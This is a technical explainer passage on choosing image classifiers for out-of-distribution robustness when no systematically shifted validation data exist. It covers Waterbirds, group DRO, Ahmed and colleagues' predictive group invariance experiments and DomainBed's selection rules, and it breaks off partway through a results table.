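# Selecting models for out-of-distribution robustness without systematically shifted validation data

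## Choosing a model when the test distribution is unknown

Model selection is the step in machine learning where developers pick one trained model from many candidates. They usually pick the one with the highest accuracy on labelled examples held back from training, which works well as long as the data after deployment resemble the data already collected. Researchers call test conditions out-of-distribution when they differ from the training data, and they call a model robust if its accuracy holds up under those conditions. Developers often have to choose a model without labelled examples from the out-of-distribution conditions it will face.

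### Training, validation and test data

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM searches for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss on the training set:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The formula contains no term for robustness, so an ERM model is the natural baseline for judging any method said to add robustness.

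Training a neural network lowers its loss through thousands of small adjustments to its weights. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Before training, they also choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Twenty hyperparameter settings with fifty checkpoints each give a thousand candidates. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) includes the choice of hyperparameters, checkpoints and architecture variants in model selection, and describes it as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the weights.

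Developers normally split their data three ways. They fit the weights on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and use the test set once, to estimate the chosen model's accuracy. If they also used the test set to choose the model, the estimate would be too high, because the chosen model's score would partly reflect luck on those examples.

When the training, validation and test sets come from a random split of one collection, the validation set is in-distribution: it has the same biases as the training set. Using it to choose a model assumes that deployment data follow the same distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that ERM can perform well under that assumption and may fail severely when it does not hold. They sort evaluation methods by whether the evaluator has labelled test data,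 unlabelled test data or none. Much of the literature uses "source domains" for the data collections available for training and "target domain" for the unseen collection. Source-only selection uses no target data, labelled or unlabelled. Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test distribution, so it can diagnose a method in the laboratory but is unavailable before deployment.

### Spurious correlations and groups

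A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails in the test condition. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study one. They pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Label and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

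An ERM model trained to convergence reached 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where it did worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Both models had near-perfect training accuracy in every group, so the problem was not visible in the training scores.

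The choice among candidates matters a good deal here. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. They varied how strongly they kept the models from fitting the training set perfectly.

| Dataset | Group DRO version | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
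| Waterbirds | Standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 91.8% | 88.3% |

On both datasets, ranking the three versions by average accuracy reverses their ranking by worst-group accuracy. A developer who selected by average accuracy on CelebA would gain 2.9 points in average accuracy but lose 47.2 points in worst-group accuracy, and so would lose the benefit of the robust training method despite having used it.

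### Systematic and non-systematic shift

Backgrounds can shift systematically or non-systematically. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, pasted objects onto scenes so that most training pictures of zebras had desert sand behind them and most pictures of birds had bamboo forest. A zebra in a bamboo forest is a systematic shift, because training included both zebras and bamboo forests but lacked the combination. A zebra in front of a waterfall is a non-systematic shift, because no training picture has a waterfall.

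Formally, a picture is a composition of semantic factors $h_s$ (the object) and non-semantic factors $h_n$ (the background). In-distribution data for class $y$ have backgrounds from $p(h_n \mid y)$, the mix typical of that class. Under systematic shift, the backgrounds come from $p(h_n \mid y')$, the mix typical of a different class $y'$. Under non-systematic shift, they fall outside the training set's range of backgrounds.

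Systematic shift is the harsher test for a model that relies on the background. For example, a classifier that uses only the background will label every zebra on sand correctly, but it can do little better than guess when a zebra is in front of a waterfall. It will mislabel every zebra in the bamboo forest, because bamboo is good evidence for "bird".

A developer without a systematically shifted validation set may still have other shifted data. For example, images of zebras in front of orchards and viaducts, scenes absent from both training and test, would make a non-systematically shifted validation set. Assembling one does not require knowing which wrong pairings will turn up later. Ahmed and colleagues tune some of their models on a set of this kind. A result obtained without systematically shifted validation data may therefore not hold when no shifted data is available at all.

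### When a validation score ranks two models correctly

Sagawa and colleagues treat the training distribution as a mixture of groups, and the possible test distributions as mixtures of the same groups in other proportions. That gives a simple way to see what a validation score can and can't do. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the validation set, $q_g$ its share in the test condition, and $a_g$ a model's accuracy on it. Then

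$$\text{validation accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\, a_g, \qquad \text{test accuracy} = \sum_g q_g\, a_g .$$

For two models A and B, let $d_g$ be A's accuracy on group $g$ minus B's. With validation weights $p_g$ and test weights $q_g$, A scores higher on validation when $\sum_g p_g d_g$ is positive and higher on the test when $\sum_g q_g d_g$ is positive. Leaving ties aside, validation ranks the pair correctly exactly when the two sums have the same sign. This holds for any weights if one model is better in every group, so validation can misrank the pair only when each model is better in some group.

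An invented example has a majority group with 80% of the validation examples and a minority group with 20%.

| | Majority | Minority | Validation (80/20) | Groups counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99.5% | 90% | 97.6% | 94.75% |
| Model B | 97% | 97% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Model A leads by 0.6 points on validation accuracy, but Model B leads by 2.25 points on group-balanced accuracy, which weights the groups equally. The models tie when the minority share is about 26.3%, little more than six percentage points above its share in the validation set, and B is better at any higher share. Both models score very well on the validation set, and the 0.6-point gap does not show that A makes more than three times as many errors as B on the minority.

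If the validation examples have group labels, the problem is fairly easy to fix by computing each $a_g$ separately and either combining them with other weights or taking the minimum. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows the common practice of selecting hyperparameters and stopping points by worst-group validation accuracy. A related correction applies to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007 to multiply each validation loss by the ratio of the input's density in the target to its density in the source, which makes the average an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the target error. In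 group notation, the weight is $q_g/p_g$, so $p_g$ cancels in the weighted average. This correction requires knowing the ratio or estimating it from target data.

Reweighting fails for a group with $p_g = 0$, because its accuracy is multiplied by zero in the validation sum and the ratio $q_g/p_g$ is undefined. Suppose deployment adds a third group to the example, made of recombined features that the validation set lacks. Model A might score 20% on it and B 80%, or the other way round, and the validation scores would be 97.6% and 97.0% in either case. Systematic shift can easily cause this. In the coloured-digit data of Ahmed and colleagues, 80% of the training digits have their own class's colour and the other 20% have colours that belong to no class, so a digit in another digit's colour never occurs. Every group in the systematically shifted test therefore has $p_g = 0$ in a validation set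 coloured the same way as the training set.

A very small $p_g$ is nearly as troublesome, because developers must estimate $a_g$ from a handful of examples. With 20 minority examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the estimate is 6.7 percentage points, about as large as the gap in minority accuracy between A and B. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that with extremely few minority examples in the validation set, group-balanced accuracy predicted test performance poorly, and choosing the highest score among many candidates inflated the estimate further.

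The two sums also assume that $a_g$ is the same in validation and test. Even with correct group weights, this assumption can fail if the makeup of a group changes. In the hierarchical-ambiguity study, most of the baseline methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of bird species inside the Waterbirds minority group changed, although the group definitions stayed the same.

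### No source-only rule always succeeds

If the target distribution can be anything, no selection rule that uses only source data can guarantee choosing the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this in Proposition 1 for any finite set of saved checkpoints in which at least two give different predictions for some input. The result also applies to rules that consider a model's confidence or internal features as well as its accuracy, including the paper's own rule, which is based on the quality of predicted probabilities.

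The proof uses two target domains that contain only the input $x$, on which checkpoints $a$ and $b$ disagree. In the first domain, the correct label is the one $a$ predicts, so checkpoints that agree with $a$ on $x$ score 100% and all others score 0%. In the second, the correct label is the one $b$ predicts, so the best checkpoints are those that agree with $b$. No checkpoint is best in both domains, because each predicts only one label for $x$. The source data and checkpoints are the same in both domains, so a deterministic source-only rule makes the same choice in both and is wrong in at least one. A randomized rule succeeds at most half the time in at least one of the domains, because its probabilities of choosing from the two non-overlapping sets of best checkpoints add up to at most one.

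The argument also holds for more realistic domains than these two, each of which repeats a single picture, with a false label in at least one. Model A is more accurate than model B on the majority, so A gets some majority example right that B gets wrong. Likewise, B is more accurate on the minority, so it gets some minority example right that A gets wrong. If each of these examples is repeated with its true label to form a domain, any choice between A and B based only on source data will be wrong for one of the two domains. The same problem arises when domains contain many different pictures. The better model for a deployment with 10% minority examples differs from the better model for one with 50%, but the source data are the same for both.

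The proposition rules out a guarantee for every target, but a rule can still work on the targets people actually meet. Liu and colleagues also give a condition under which a source ranking carries over. In it, a checkpoint's target score is an increasing function $\psi$ of its source score, plus a remainder $\varepsilon$ specific to that checkpoint. If one checkpoint leads another by more, after applying $\psi$, than the largest difference between any two remainders, it also leads on the target. The invented example fails this test when $\psi$ leaves scores unchanged. With groups counted equally, A's remainder is −2.85 points and B's is zero, and this difference is much larger than A's lead of 0.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and developers can't check it in advance because the remainders depend on target labels.

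Even unlabelled target data would not always show which model to choose. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) simulates a selector that uses summary statistics of the input variables to choose between two predictors, only one of which uses a variable X. The predictor with X is better when the shift affects a certain other variable, but worse when X itself shifts strongly. The study constructs pairs of these shifts that leave the observed inputs with the same distribution. The selector then picks each predictor equally often under both shifts, and its error falls between those of the two fixed predictors.

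Every selection rule therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, about how the training and test distributions are related. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two common ones. Choosing by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains assumes that test examples follow a similar distribution. Holding out one whole domain at a time assumes that training and test domains are drawn from a common distribution over domains. They conclude that a robust training method is incomplete without a selection rule.

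According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a useful assumption is approximately true in real problems and lets a suitable algorithm gain accuracy when it holds. Meeting both requirements is hard, since strong assumptions tend to be false and weak ones tend to have no practical consequences. For models A and B, expecting the minority to stay below a quarter of the data is enough to justify A, and expecting it to make up half is enough to justify B. The validation set can't show which expectation is right, so the evidence has to come from knowledge of where the model will be used.

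## Tuning on coloured digits and pasted objects with three kinds of validation set

Ahmed and colleagues built distribution shifts by hand to measure how much each kind of validation data helps when selecting image classifiers. They trained the same families of models, chose the hyperparameters in four ways using three kinds of validation data, and tested every choice under the same shifts. They conclude that developers can improve on an ERM reference model even without systematically shifted validation data. That conclusion covers both developers who have some other shifted data and developers who have none, but the results differ a great deal between the two groups.

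### The datasets and their tests

All three datasets have nine classes and follow the scheme of the coloured digits described earlier, with 80% of the training images in their own class's colour or scene. In Coloured MNIST the classes are the handwritten digits 1 to 9, and each has its own colour, such as red for 3 and blue for 8. The other 20% of the digits have one of ten neutral colours, each at least 50 units from every class colour in RGB space. COCO-on-Colours contains boats, dogs, buses and other objects cut out of the COCO photograph collection and pasted onto plain backgrounds coloured by the same scheme. COCO-on-Places, the dataset with the zebras on sand, has the same objects in front of photographed scenes. Its neutral scenes are a kasbah, a lighthouse, a pagoda and a rock arch. Both COCO datasets are small, with 800 training images per class at 64 by 64 pixels.

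Ahmed and colleagues call images with their own class's background the majority group and all other images the minority group, whatever their labels. Each dataset has four tests. Three measure accuracy, one each in distribution, under systematic shift and under non-systematic shift. The fourth, the anomaly test, shows objects from a tenth class (the digit 0, or motorcycles) on the class backgrounds, and a good classifier should be unsure about them.

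The anomaly score is average precision, which is higher when the classifier is less confident about the anomalies than about ordinary objects on unseen backgrounds. About one image in ten is an anomaly, so a random ranking would score about 10%. The ERM models scored between 5.5% and 9.2%, so they tended to be more confident about a zero in a familiar colour than about a 3 in an unfamiliar one.

With nine classes, random guessing gives 11.1% accuracy on the other tests. On COCO-on-Colours, the ERM model scored 90.6% in distribution and 1.1% under systematic shift, far below guessing, because it based its predictions on the background almost every time.

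Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, argue that the coloured digits do not test systematic generalisation. Their definition requires some pairs of label and spurious feature to have zero probability in training but positive probability in the test. They write that Ahmed and colleagues trained their model on every combination of colour and digit.

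The dataset's construction contradicts this. Nine digits and nine class colours make 81 pairs, and the training set contains only the nine that match a digit with its own colour. The systematic test uses the other 72. A red 4, for example, can appear in the test but never in training, so the dataset meets Tsirigotis and colleagues' definition.

Their description does fit a variant that Ahmed and colleagues trained for comparison, in which the minority digits took the class colours of other digits. With that variant, ordinary ERM reached 97.6% under systematic shift, compared with 38.7% when the minority colours were neutral. If the main experiments had used it, a robust method could have improved very little on ERM.

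However, the coloured digits are an easier case than sMPI3D, the benchmark of Tsirigotis and colleagues, because a fifth of their training examples have colours that carry no information about the digit. sMPI3D contains photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. Each shape appears in only some of the colours, and the dataset reserves no neutral colours for a minority group. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot work when the spurious correlation holds throughout the training set.

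### Inferring the groups from an early ERM model

The robust methods in the comparison need each training image labelled as majority or minority, but developers seldom have these labels. Ahmed and colleagues infer them from an ERM model trained for one epoch. Networks tend to learn easy features such as colour first, so this early model's errors help indicate which group an image belongs to.

The method comes from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It borrows the penalty of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every group at once. Take the reference model's logits $\Phi(x_i)$, which are its raw class scores before they become probabilities, and multiply them by a dummy number $\bar w$ whose value is 1. Let $q_i(e)$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to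 group $e$. The penalty for that group is

$$\left\| \nabla_{\bar w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(\bar w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\| \quad \text{at } \bar w = 1 .$$

IRM changes the model to make this small, whereas Creager and colleagues keep the model fixed and change the group assignments to make it as large as possible, so that the groups violate the invariance principle as much as possible.

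With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative for one example is the average of the logits, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the logit of the correct label. It is negative when the model favours the correct label and positive when it favours others. Derivatives of opposite sign cancel within a group, so the total over two groups is largest when the split puts all the negative derivatives in one group and all the positive ones in the other. If the reference model relies on colour, the examples with negative derivatives are mostly the digits in their own colour.

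Creager and colleagues prove a version of this for binary labels and features. When the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the worst-case groups split the examples by whether that feature agrees with the label. When the model also uses valid features, they give no guarantee, although the groups may still be useful.

For each class, Ahmed and colleagues train a small network to predict the group from the reference model's features. They regularise the network to keep it from memorising the hard examples. The inferred groups matched the true ones with 97.3% accuracy on Coloured MNIST, 98.2% on COCO-on-Colours and 80.4% on COCO-on-Places. If the last figure is plain accuracy over all images, it is poor, because assigning every image to the majority group would score 80%. Scenes are harder to learn in one epoch than flat colours, so the reference model probably used a mixture of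 scene and object on COCO-on-Places.

### The predictive group invariance penalty

Predictive group invariance (PGI), the training method that Ahmed and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the ERM loss when a model predicts differently for the two groups of the same class. For class $c$, let $\bar p_c$ be the model's average predicted distribution over the majority images and $\bar q_c$ its average over the minority images. The training objective is

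$$\ell_{\text{ERM}}(\theta, w) + \lambda \sum_{c} \sum_{y} \bar q_c(y)\, \log \frac{\bar q_c(y)}{\bar p_c(y)} ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights that turn an image into features, $w$ for the last layer that turns features into predictions, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The penalty changes only $\theta$. The last layer learns from the ERM loss alone, so the penalty acts on the features and not on how the last layer reads them.

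Suppose a network relies on colour early in training. It gives red 3s an average probability of 99% of being a 3, but gives 3s in neutral colours only 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over the remaining eight digits. If the missing 1% for red 3s is spread evenly too, the penalty for this class is

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.99} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.075}{0.00125} \approx 2.09 .$$

If the network used shape and gave both sets of 3s the same average prediction, the penalty would be zero.

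KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Ahmed and colleagues chose the order that pulls the minority's predictions towards the majority's, reasoning that the majority is easy and the model's average prediction for it is already mostly right. This choice assumes that there is exactly one easy group. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) applies PGI to data in which every domain contains a bias. It describes the direction as unclear in that case and treats the majority domain as the easy group.

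A network with zero penalty may still rely on colour. It could classify a digit by its colour when that colour is one of the nine class colours, and by its shape otherwise. It would classify both training groups correctly and incur no penalty, but misclassify every systematically shifted digit.

The ERM model on Coloured MNIST already behaves partly like this. It misclassifies 0.4% of the in-distribution test digits, so even if all those errors fall in the minority fifth, it gets 98% of the minority digits right. Under systematic shift, it gets 61% of digits wrong. An ERM model would therefore probably also have a small PGI penalty by the end of training. The penalty can only have much effect early, while the network still predicts the minority badly. Ahmed and colleagues do introduce it after the first epoch and increase its weight linearly from there.

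They compare PGI with eight other methods that use the same inferred groups. IRMv1 is the practical form of IRM, and REx penalises the variance of the average loss between groups. Group DRO is the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues, and Reweight multiplies the majority's loss by $1/(\lambda+1)$. cIRMv1, cREx and cGroupDRO apply IRMv1, REx and group DRO separately within each class. cMMD uses a distance called maximum mean discrepancy to match the distribution of the network's features between the two groups of each class.

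### Results with each kind of validation data

Ahmed and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters using one of four scores. For most methods, the hyperparameters were the penalty weight and the number of epochs over which to raise it.

- Non-systematic plus systematic (NS+S) uses equal amounts of data with unseen backgrounds and data with recombined class backgrounds.
- Non-systematic only (NS) uses the data with unseen backgrounds. These differ from the unseen backgrounds in the test.
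- Non-systematic plus in-distribution (NS+ID) averages the accuracy on unseen backgrounds and the accuracy on in-distribution data, with equal weight.
- In-distribution only (ID) uses data with the same 80/20 mix as the training set.

The systematic half of the NS+S set has the same kind of recombined backgrounds as the systematic test, so selecting on NS+S is close to oracle selection and serves here as a ceiling. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, for the method that Ahmed and colleagues show for each score. The last column is the anomaly score.

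| Dataset | Tuning | Method | In-distribution | Non-systematic | Systematic | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | none | ERM | 99.6 | 53.3 | 38.7 ± 2.3 | 7.7 |
| | ID | PGI | 99.7 | 63.6 | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 11.8 |
| | NS+ID | PGI | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 ± 0.5 | 76.1 |
| | NS | PGI | 99.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 ± 0.4 | 76.0 |
| | NS+S | PGI | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 89.4 |
| COCO-on-Colours | none | ERM | 90.6 | 26.8 | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 5.5 |
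| | ID | cMMD | 92.5 | 44.6 | 10.5 ± 1.0 | 6.1 |
| | NS+ID | PGI | 85.8 | 51.0 | 38.9 ± 2.3 | 15.7 |
| | NS | PGI | 85.8 | 51.0 | 38.9 ± 2.3 | 15.7 |
| | NS+S | PGI | 78.2 | 55.6 | 51.6 ± 3.1 | 18.8 |
| COCO-on-Places | none | ERM | 81.1 | 45.3 | 29.2 ± 1.2 | 9.2 |
| | ID | PGI | 81.0 | 47.6 | 31.9 ± 0.9 | 9.6 |
| | NS+ID | cMMD | 79.6 | 49.4 | 35.9 ± 0.7 | 9.8 |
| | NS | cMMD | 79.6 | 49.4 | 35.9 ± 0.7 | 9.8 |
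| | NS+S | cMMD | 79.6 | 49.4 | 35.9 ± 0.7 | 9.8 |

Every tuned model in the table beats ERM under systematic shift. We can compare results across datasets by treating the difference between the NS+S and ERM scores as the available gain, then computing what fraction of it each of the other models achieves.

| Dataset | Available gain | NS | NS+ID | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 59.8 points | 98% | 98% | 33% |
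| COCO-on-Colours | 50.5 points | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| COCO-on-Places | 6.7 points | 100% | 100% | 41% |

Validation data with unseen backgrounds recovers most of the gain on all three datasets, even though it contains none of the wrong pairings in the test set. In-distribution data recovers between a fifth and two fifths of the gain.

Some of these percentages make the models look better than they are. The 10.5% on COCO-on-Colours is nearly ten times the ERM score but slightly below chance. On COCO-on-Places, the ceiling used for comparison is low. PGI with NS+S tuning reached 42.7% when Ahmed and colleagues replaced the inferred groups with the true ones, and in-distribution tuning recovers only 20% of the gain measured against that higher ceiling.

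Accuracy on unseen backgrounds is also an imperfect guide to accuracy on recombined ones. On COCO-on-Colours with NS tuning, cMMD did better than PGI on unseen backgrounds (55.0% against 51.0%) but much worse on recombined ones (27.4% against 38.9%). The cMMD model may still use the class colours when they are present and rely on the object only when they are absent, which wouldn't show up on a validation set without class colours.

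Adding in-distribution accuracy to the score made no difference to PGI on COCO-on-Colours, but it greatly changed the results for methods with a steeper trade-off. Group DRO scored 43.2% under systematic shift and 40.3% in distribution with NS tuning, but 5.7% and 90.7% with NS+ID tuning. Reweight fell from 39.8% to 10.6% under systematic shift. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that developers who know how often they will meet shifted data could build that proportion into the validation set. This is sensible, but judging by the group DRO results, the proportion could determine whether the selected model has any robustness.

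### Where the gain from in-distribution tuning comes from

It is a little surprising that selecting by in-distribution accuracy recovers any robustness, because it looks like the wrong score for this problem. The penalised models may already be more robust than ERM on average, whichever setting the developer picks, or their more robust settings may also have higher in-distribution accuracy.

For every method except the two group DRO methods, Ahmed and colleagues searched over 17 penalty weights from 0.0001 to 100,000, with three ramp lengths for each, which makes 51 settings. Zero is not among the weights, so the search could never return plain ERM. The researchers had already decided to use a penalty before they tuned on in-distribution accuracy.

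Still, some settings in the grid are practically equivalent to ERM. In the example above, a penalty of 2.09 for each of the nine classes sums to 18.8, which adds less than 0.002 to the loss at a weight of 0.0001. By contrast, the example commands that Ahmed and colleagues published with their code use PGI weights of 50 and 100. If a strong penalty lowers in-distribution accuracy, ID tuning can always select a weight close to zero.

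The paper reports results only for the winning setting, not the whole grid, so we can't tell whether in-distribution (ID) tuning beats picking a setting at random. The next table gives a partial answer by showing how widely systematic-shift accuracy varied across all nine methods with ID tuning only.

| Dataset | ERM | Lowest of nine | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 38.7% | 40.3% | 51.1% | 58.2% |
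| COCO-on-Colours | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| COCO-on-Places | 29.2% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 31.9% |

On Coloured MNIST all nine methods beat ERM, although they work in different ways. Since every method shows this gain, it most likely comes from the candidate models, and ID tuning missed most of it. NS tuning found a setting in the PGI grid with 97.5% accuracy under systematic shift and 99.3% in distribution. ID tuning picked one that was 0.4 points better in distribution (99.7%) but 39 points worse under shift (58.2%).

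The evidence for a general gain is much weaker on the two COCO datasets. The median method improved on ERM by 0.9 points on COCO-on-Colours and 0.1 on COCO-on-Places, and at least two methods did worse than ERM on each dataset. PGI scored only 2.8% on COCO-on-Colours with ID tuning, which is 3% of the gain it achieved with NS+S tuning. On COCO-on-Places, only PGI and cMMD improved on ERM by more than a point.

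Even that improvement depended on using the inferred groups. With the true groups, ID tuning gave 29.2% on COCO-on-Places for both PGI and cMMD, the same as ERM. The true groups helped PGI considerably when the researchers tuned on shifted data, so they would probably have helped here too if ID tuning reliably kept a useful penalty. Many settings may have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, in which case ID tuning picks a robust one partly by luck.

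In a later experiment, in-distribution tuning removed almost all of the gain. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) trained PGI and cMMD on PC-MNIST, a two-class digit dataset, and inferred the groups with Creager and colleagues' method. Each image has two spurious features, a colour and a patch, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

| Method | Test accuracy, in-distribution selection | Test accuracy, oracle selection |
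|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| PGI | 51.1% | 64.3% |
| cMMD | 51.4% | 65.1% |

Some of the penalised candidates were about ten points better than the best ERM model, but in-distribution selection chose none of them. The wrong labels explain a good part of this. A model that uses only the shape of the digit can score about 75% on the validation set, whereas models that exploit colour and patch scored about 90%. The ideal model would therefore trail by 15 points and be rejected. On the Coloured MNIST of Ahmed and colleagues, whose labels are correct, a robust model trailed by less than half a point, so in-distribution selection was much less likely to exclude it.

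Coloured MNIST is also favourable because its majority and minority groups meet the two conditions that Chen and colleagues derive as necessary for invariance across groups to remove a spurious feature. The link between the feature and the label must vary between the groups, and the groups must have the same proportions of labels. With two spurious features of unequal strength, as in PC-MNIST, the split reveals only the stronger one, and the best classifier under the penalty still uses the weaker one.

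### Choosing the method as well as the setting

The main results of Ahmed and colleagues show, for each score, only the method that did best under the two shifts. A developer without shifted test data can't choose a method that way, and would have to use the same score as for the other hyperparameters. The table below estimates the outcome from the full results in their appendix, using test accuracy in place of the corresponding validation score. It shows the method with the highest in-distribution test accuracy for ID tuning, and the one with the highest non-systematic test accuracy for NS tuning.

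| Tuning | Dataset | Method shown in the paper | Systematic | Method chosen by the score | Systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Coloured MNIST | PGI | 58.2% | REx | 50.9% |
| ID | COCO-on-Colours | cMMD | 10.5% | cMMD | 10.5% |
| ID | COCO-on-Places | PGI | 31.9% | Reweight | 29.4% |
| NS | Coloured MNIST | PGI | 97.5% | PGI | 97.5% |
| NS | COCO-on-Colours | PGI | 38.9% | cMMD | 27.4% |
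| NS | COCO-on-Places | cMMD | 35.9% | cMMD | 35.9% |

With only in-distribution validation data, the gain over ERM on Coloured MNIST falls from 19.5 points to 12.2. The choice of REx there is nearly arbitrary, because the in-distribution scores of all nine methods are within 0.1 points of each other. On COCO-on-Places, the gain falls from 2.7 points to 0.2, which is too small to show that the chosen model is better than ERM.

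The case for non-systematic validation data holds up better. Only the COCO-on-Colours result changes, and the model chosen there still recovers 52% of the available gain.

### Group labels behind the inferred groups

In-distribution tuning also used a small number of group labels. To design the network that infers the groups, Ahmed and colleagues used the true group labels of 20 in-distribution validation images per class in Coloured MNIST, 180 in all. They kept this design for the COCO datasets, but again used small labelled sets to tune one hyperparameter of the group inference separately on each dataset.

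That is a small number of labels, but anyone who can supply them already knows which feature is spurious. On COCO-on-Colours, a developer could have used that knowledge more directly by comparing candidates' accuracy on the minority. The ERM model's overall score of 90.6% means its minority accuracy could be as low as 53%, so the comparison might have separated good candidates from bad ones. This would have helped little on Coloured MNIST, where even the ERM model gets at least 98% of the minority right. Tsirigotis and colleagues later avoided using group labels in validation by grouping the images according to a biased model's predictions.

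The quality of the inferred groups matters. On COCO-on-Places, using the true groups instead of the inferred ones raised PGI's accuracy under systematic shift by 6.4 points with NS+S tuning and by 5.4 points with NS tuning. Both gains were larger than the gain over ERM with in-distribution tuning. In preliminary experiments, random groups gave much worse results than inferred ones. Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that developers could tune the group inference by ordinary validation accuracy, without group labels. They did not try this, so the loss in accuracy from going without the labels is unknown.

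## Choosing by accuracy on held-out training-domain data in DomainBed and WILDS

The experiments with coloured digits and pasted objects used a single training collection, and the researchers had to infer its groups. Many developers instead have data from several hospitals, cameras or websites, and know where each example came from. Domain generalisation means training a model on several such sources, called domains, and testing it on a domain it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed testbed to compare domain generalisation methods on the same data with the same selection rules.

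### How DomainBed compares methods

DomainBed contains seven image datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 3 | How often a digit's colour agrees with its label |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 | The angle of the digits, from 0° to 75° |
| VLCS | 4 | The photo collection |
| PACS | 4 | Photographs, art, cartoons or sketches |
| Office-Home | 4 | Art, clip art, product pictures or ordinary photographs |
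| Terra Incognita | 4 | The location of a wildlife camera |
| DomainNet | 6 | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings |

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold out one domain as the target, train on the others, and repeat until every domain has been the target. They split each domain 80/20, train on the larger parts of the training domains, and select models on the smaller parts. For each method and target, they draw 20 random hyperparameter settings. They run the entire study three times with new settings, initial weights and splits, so the error bars include random variation from the hyperparameter search. They train 45,900 networks in total.

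DomainBed compares ERM with eight other methods. IRM and group DRO treat the domains as groups. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features, and MMD penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between the domains' features. DANN and its class-by-class version, C-DANN, train features that a second network can't use to tell the domains apart. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG repeatedly sets some source domains aside during training to imitate a shift.

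### Three selection rules

Training-domain validation pools the 20% of data held back from each source domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues (2010) to support the method's assumption that source and target data are alike. The theorem bounds a classifier's target error by its source error plus a measure of the distance between the domains. The bound is reassuring when the domains are close, but if they are far apart, developers can learn little from a one-point difference in source accuracy.

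Leave-one-domain-out validation scores a hyperparameter setting on domains missing from training. Suppose the training domains are photographs, cartoons and sketches. For each setting, the developer trains three models, each on two of the domains, and measures each model's accuracy on the domain left out. The developer then picks the setting with the highest average accuracy and retrains with it on all three domains. This method assumes that all domains come from a common distribution. It also requires three training runs per setting instead of one, and every score comes from a model trained on less varied data than the final one.

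Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, so they limit it to one query per hyperparameter setting, using only the last checkpoint of each run. The result can be too high because the rule uses the target distribution, or too low because it doesn't allow early stopping.

### ERM under each rule

The table gives ERM's average target accuracy in per cent. The last row shows the best average among the other eight methods.

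| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
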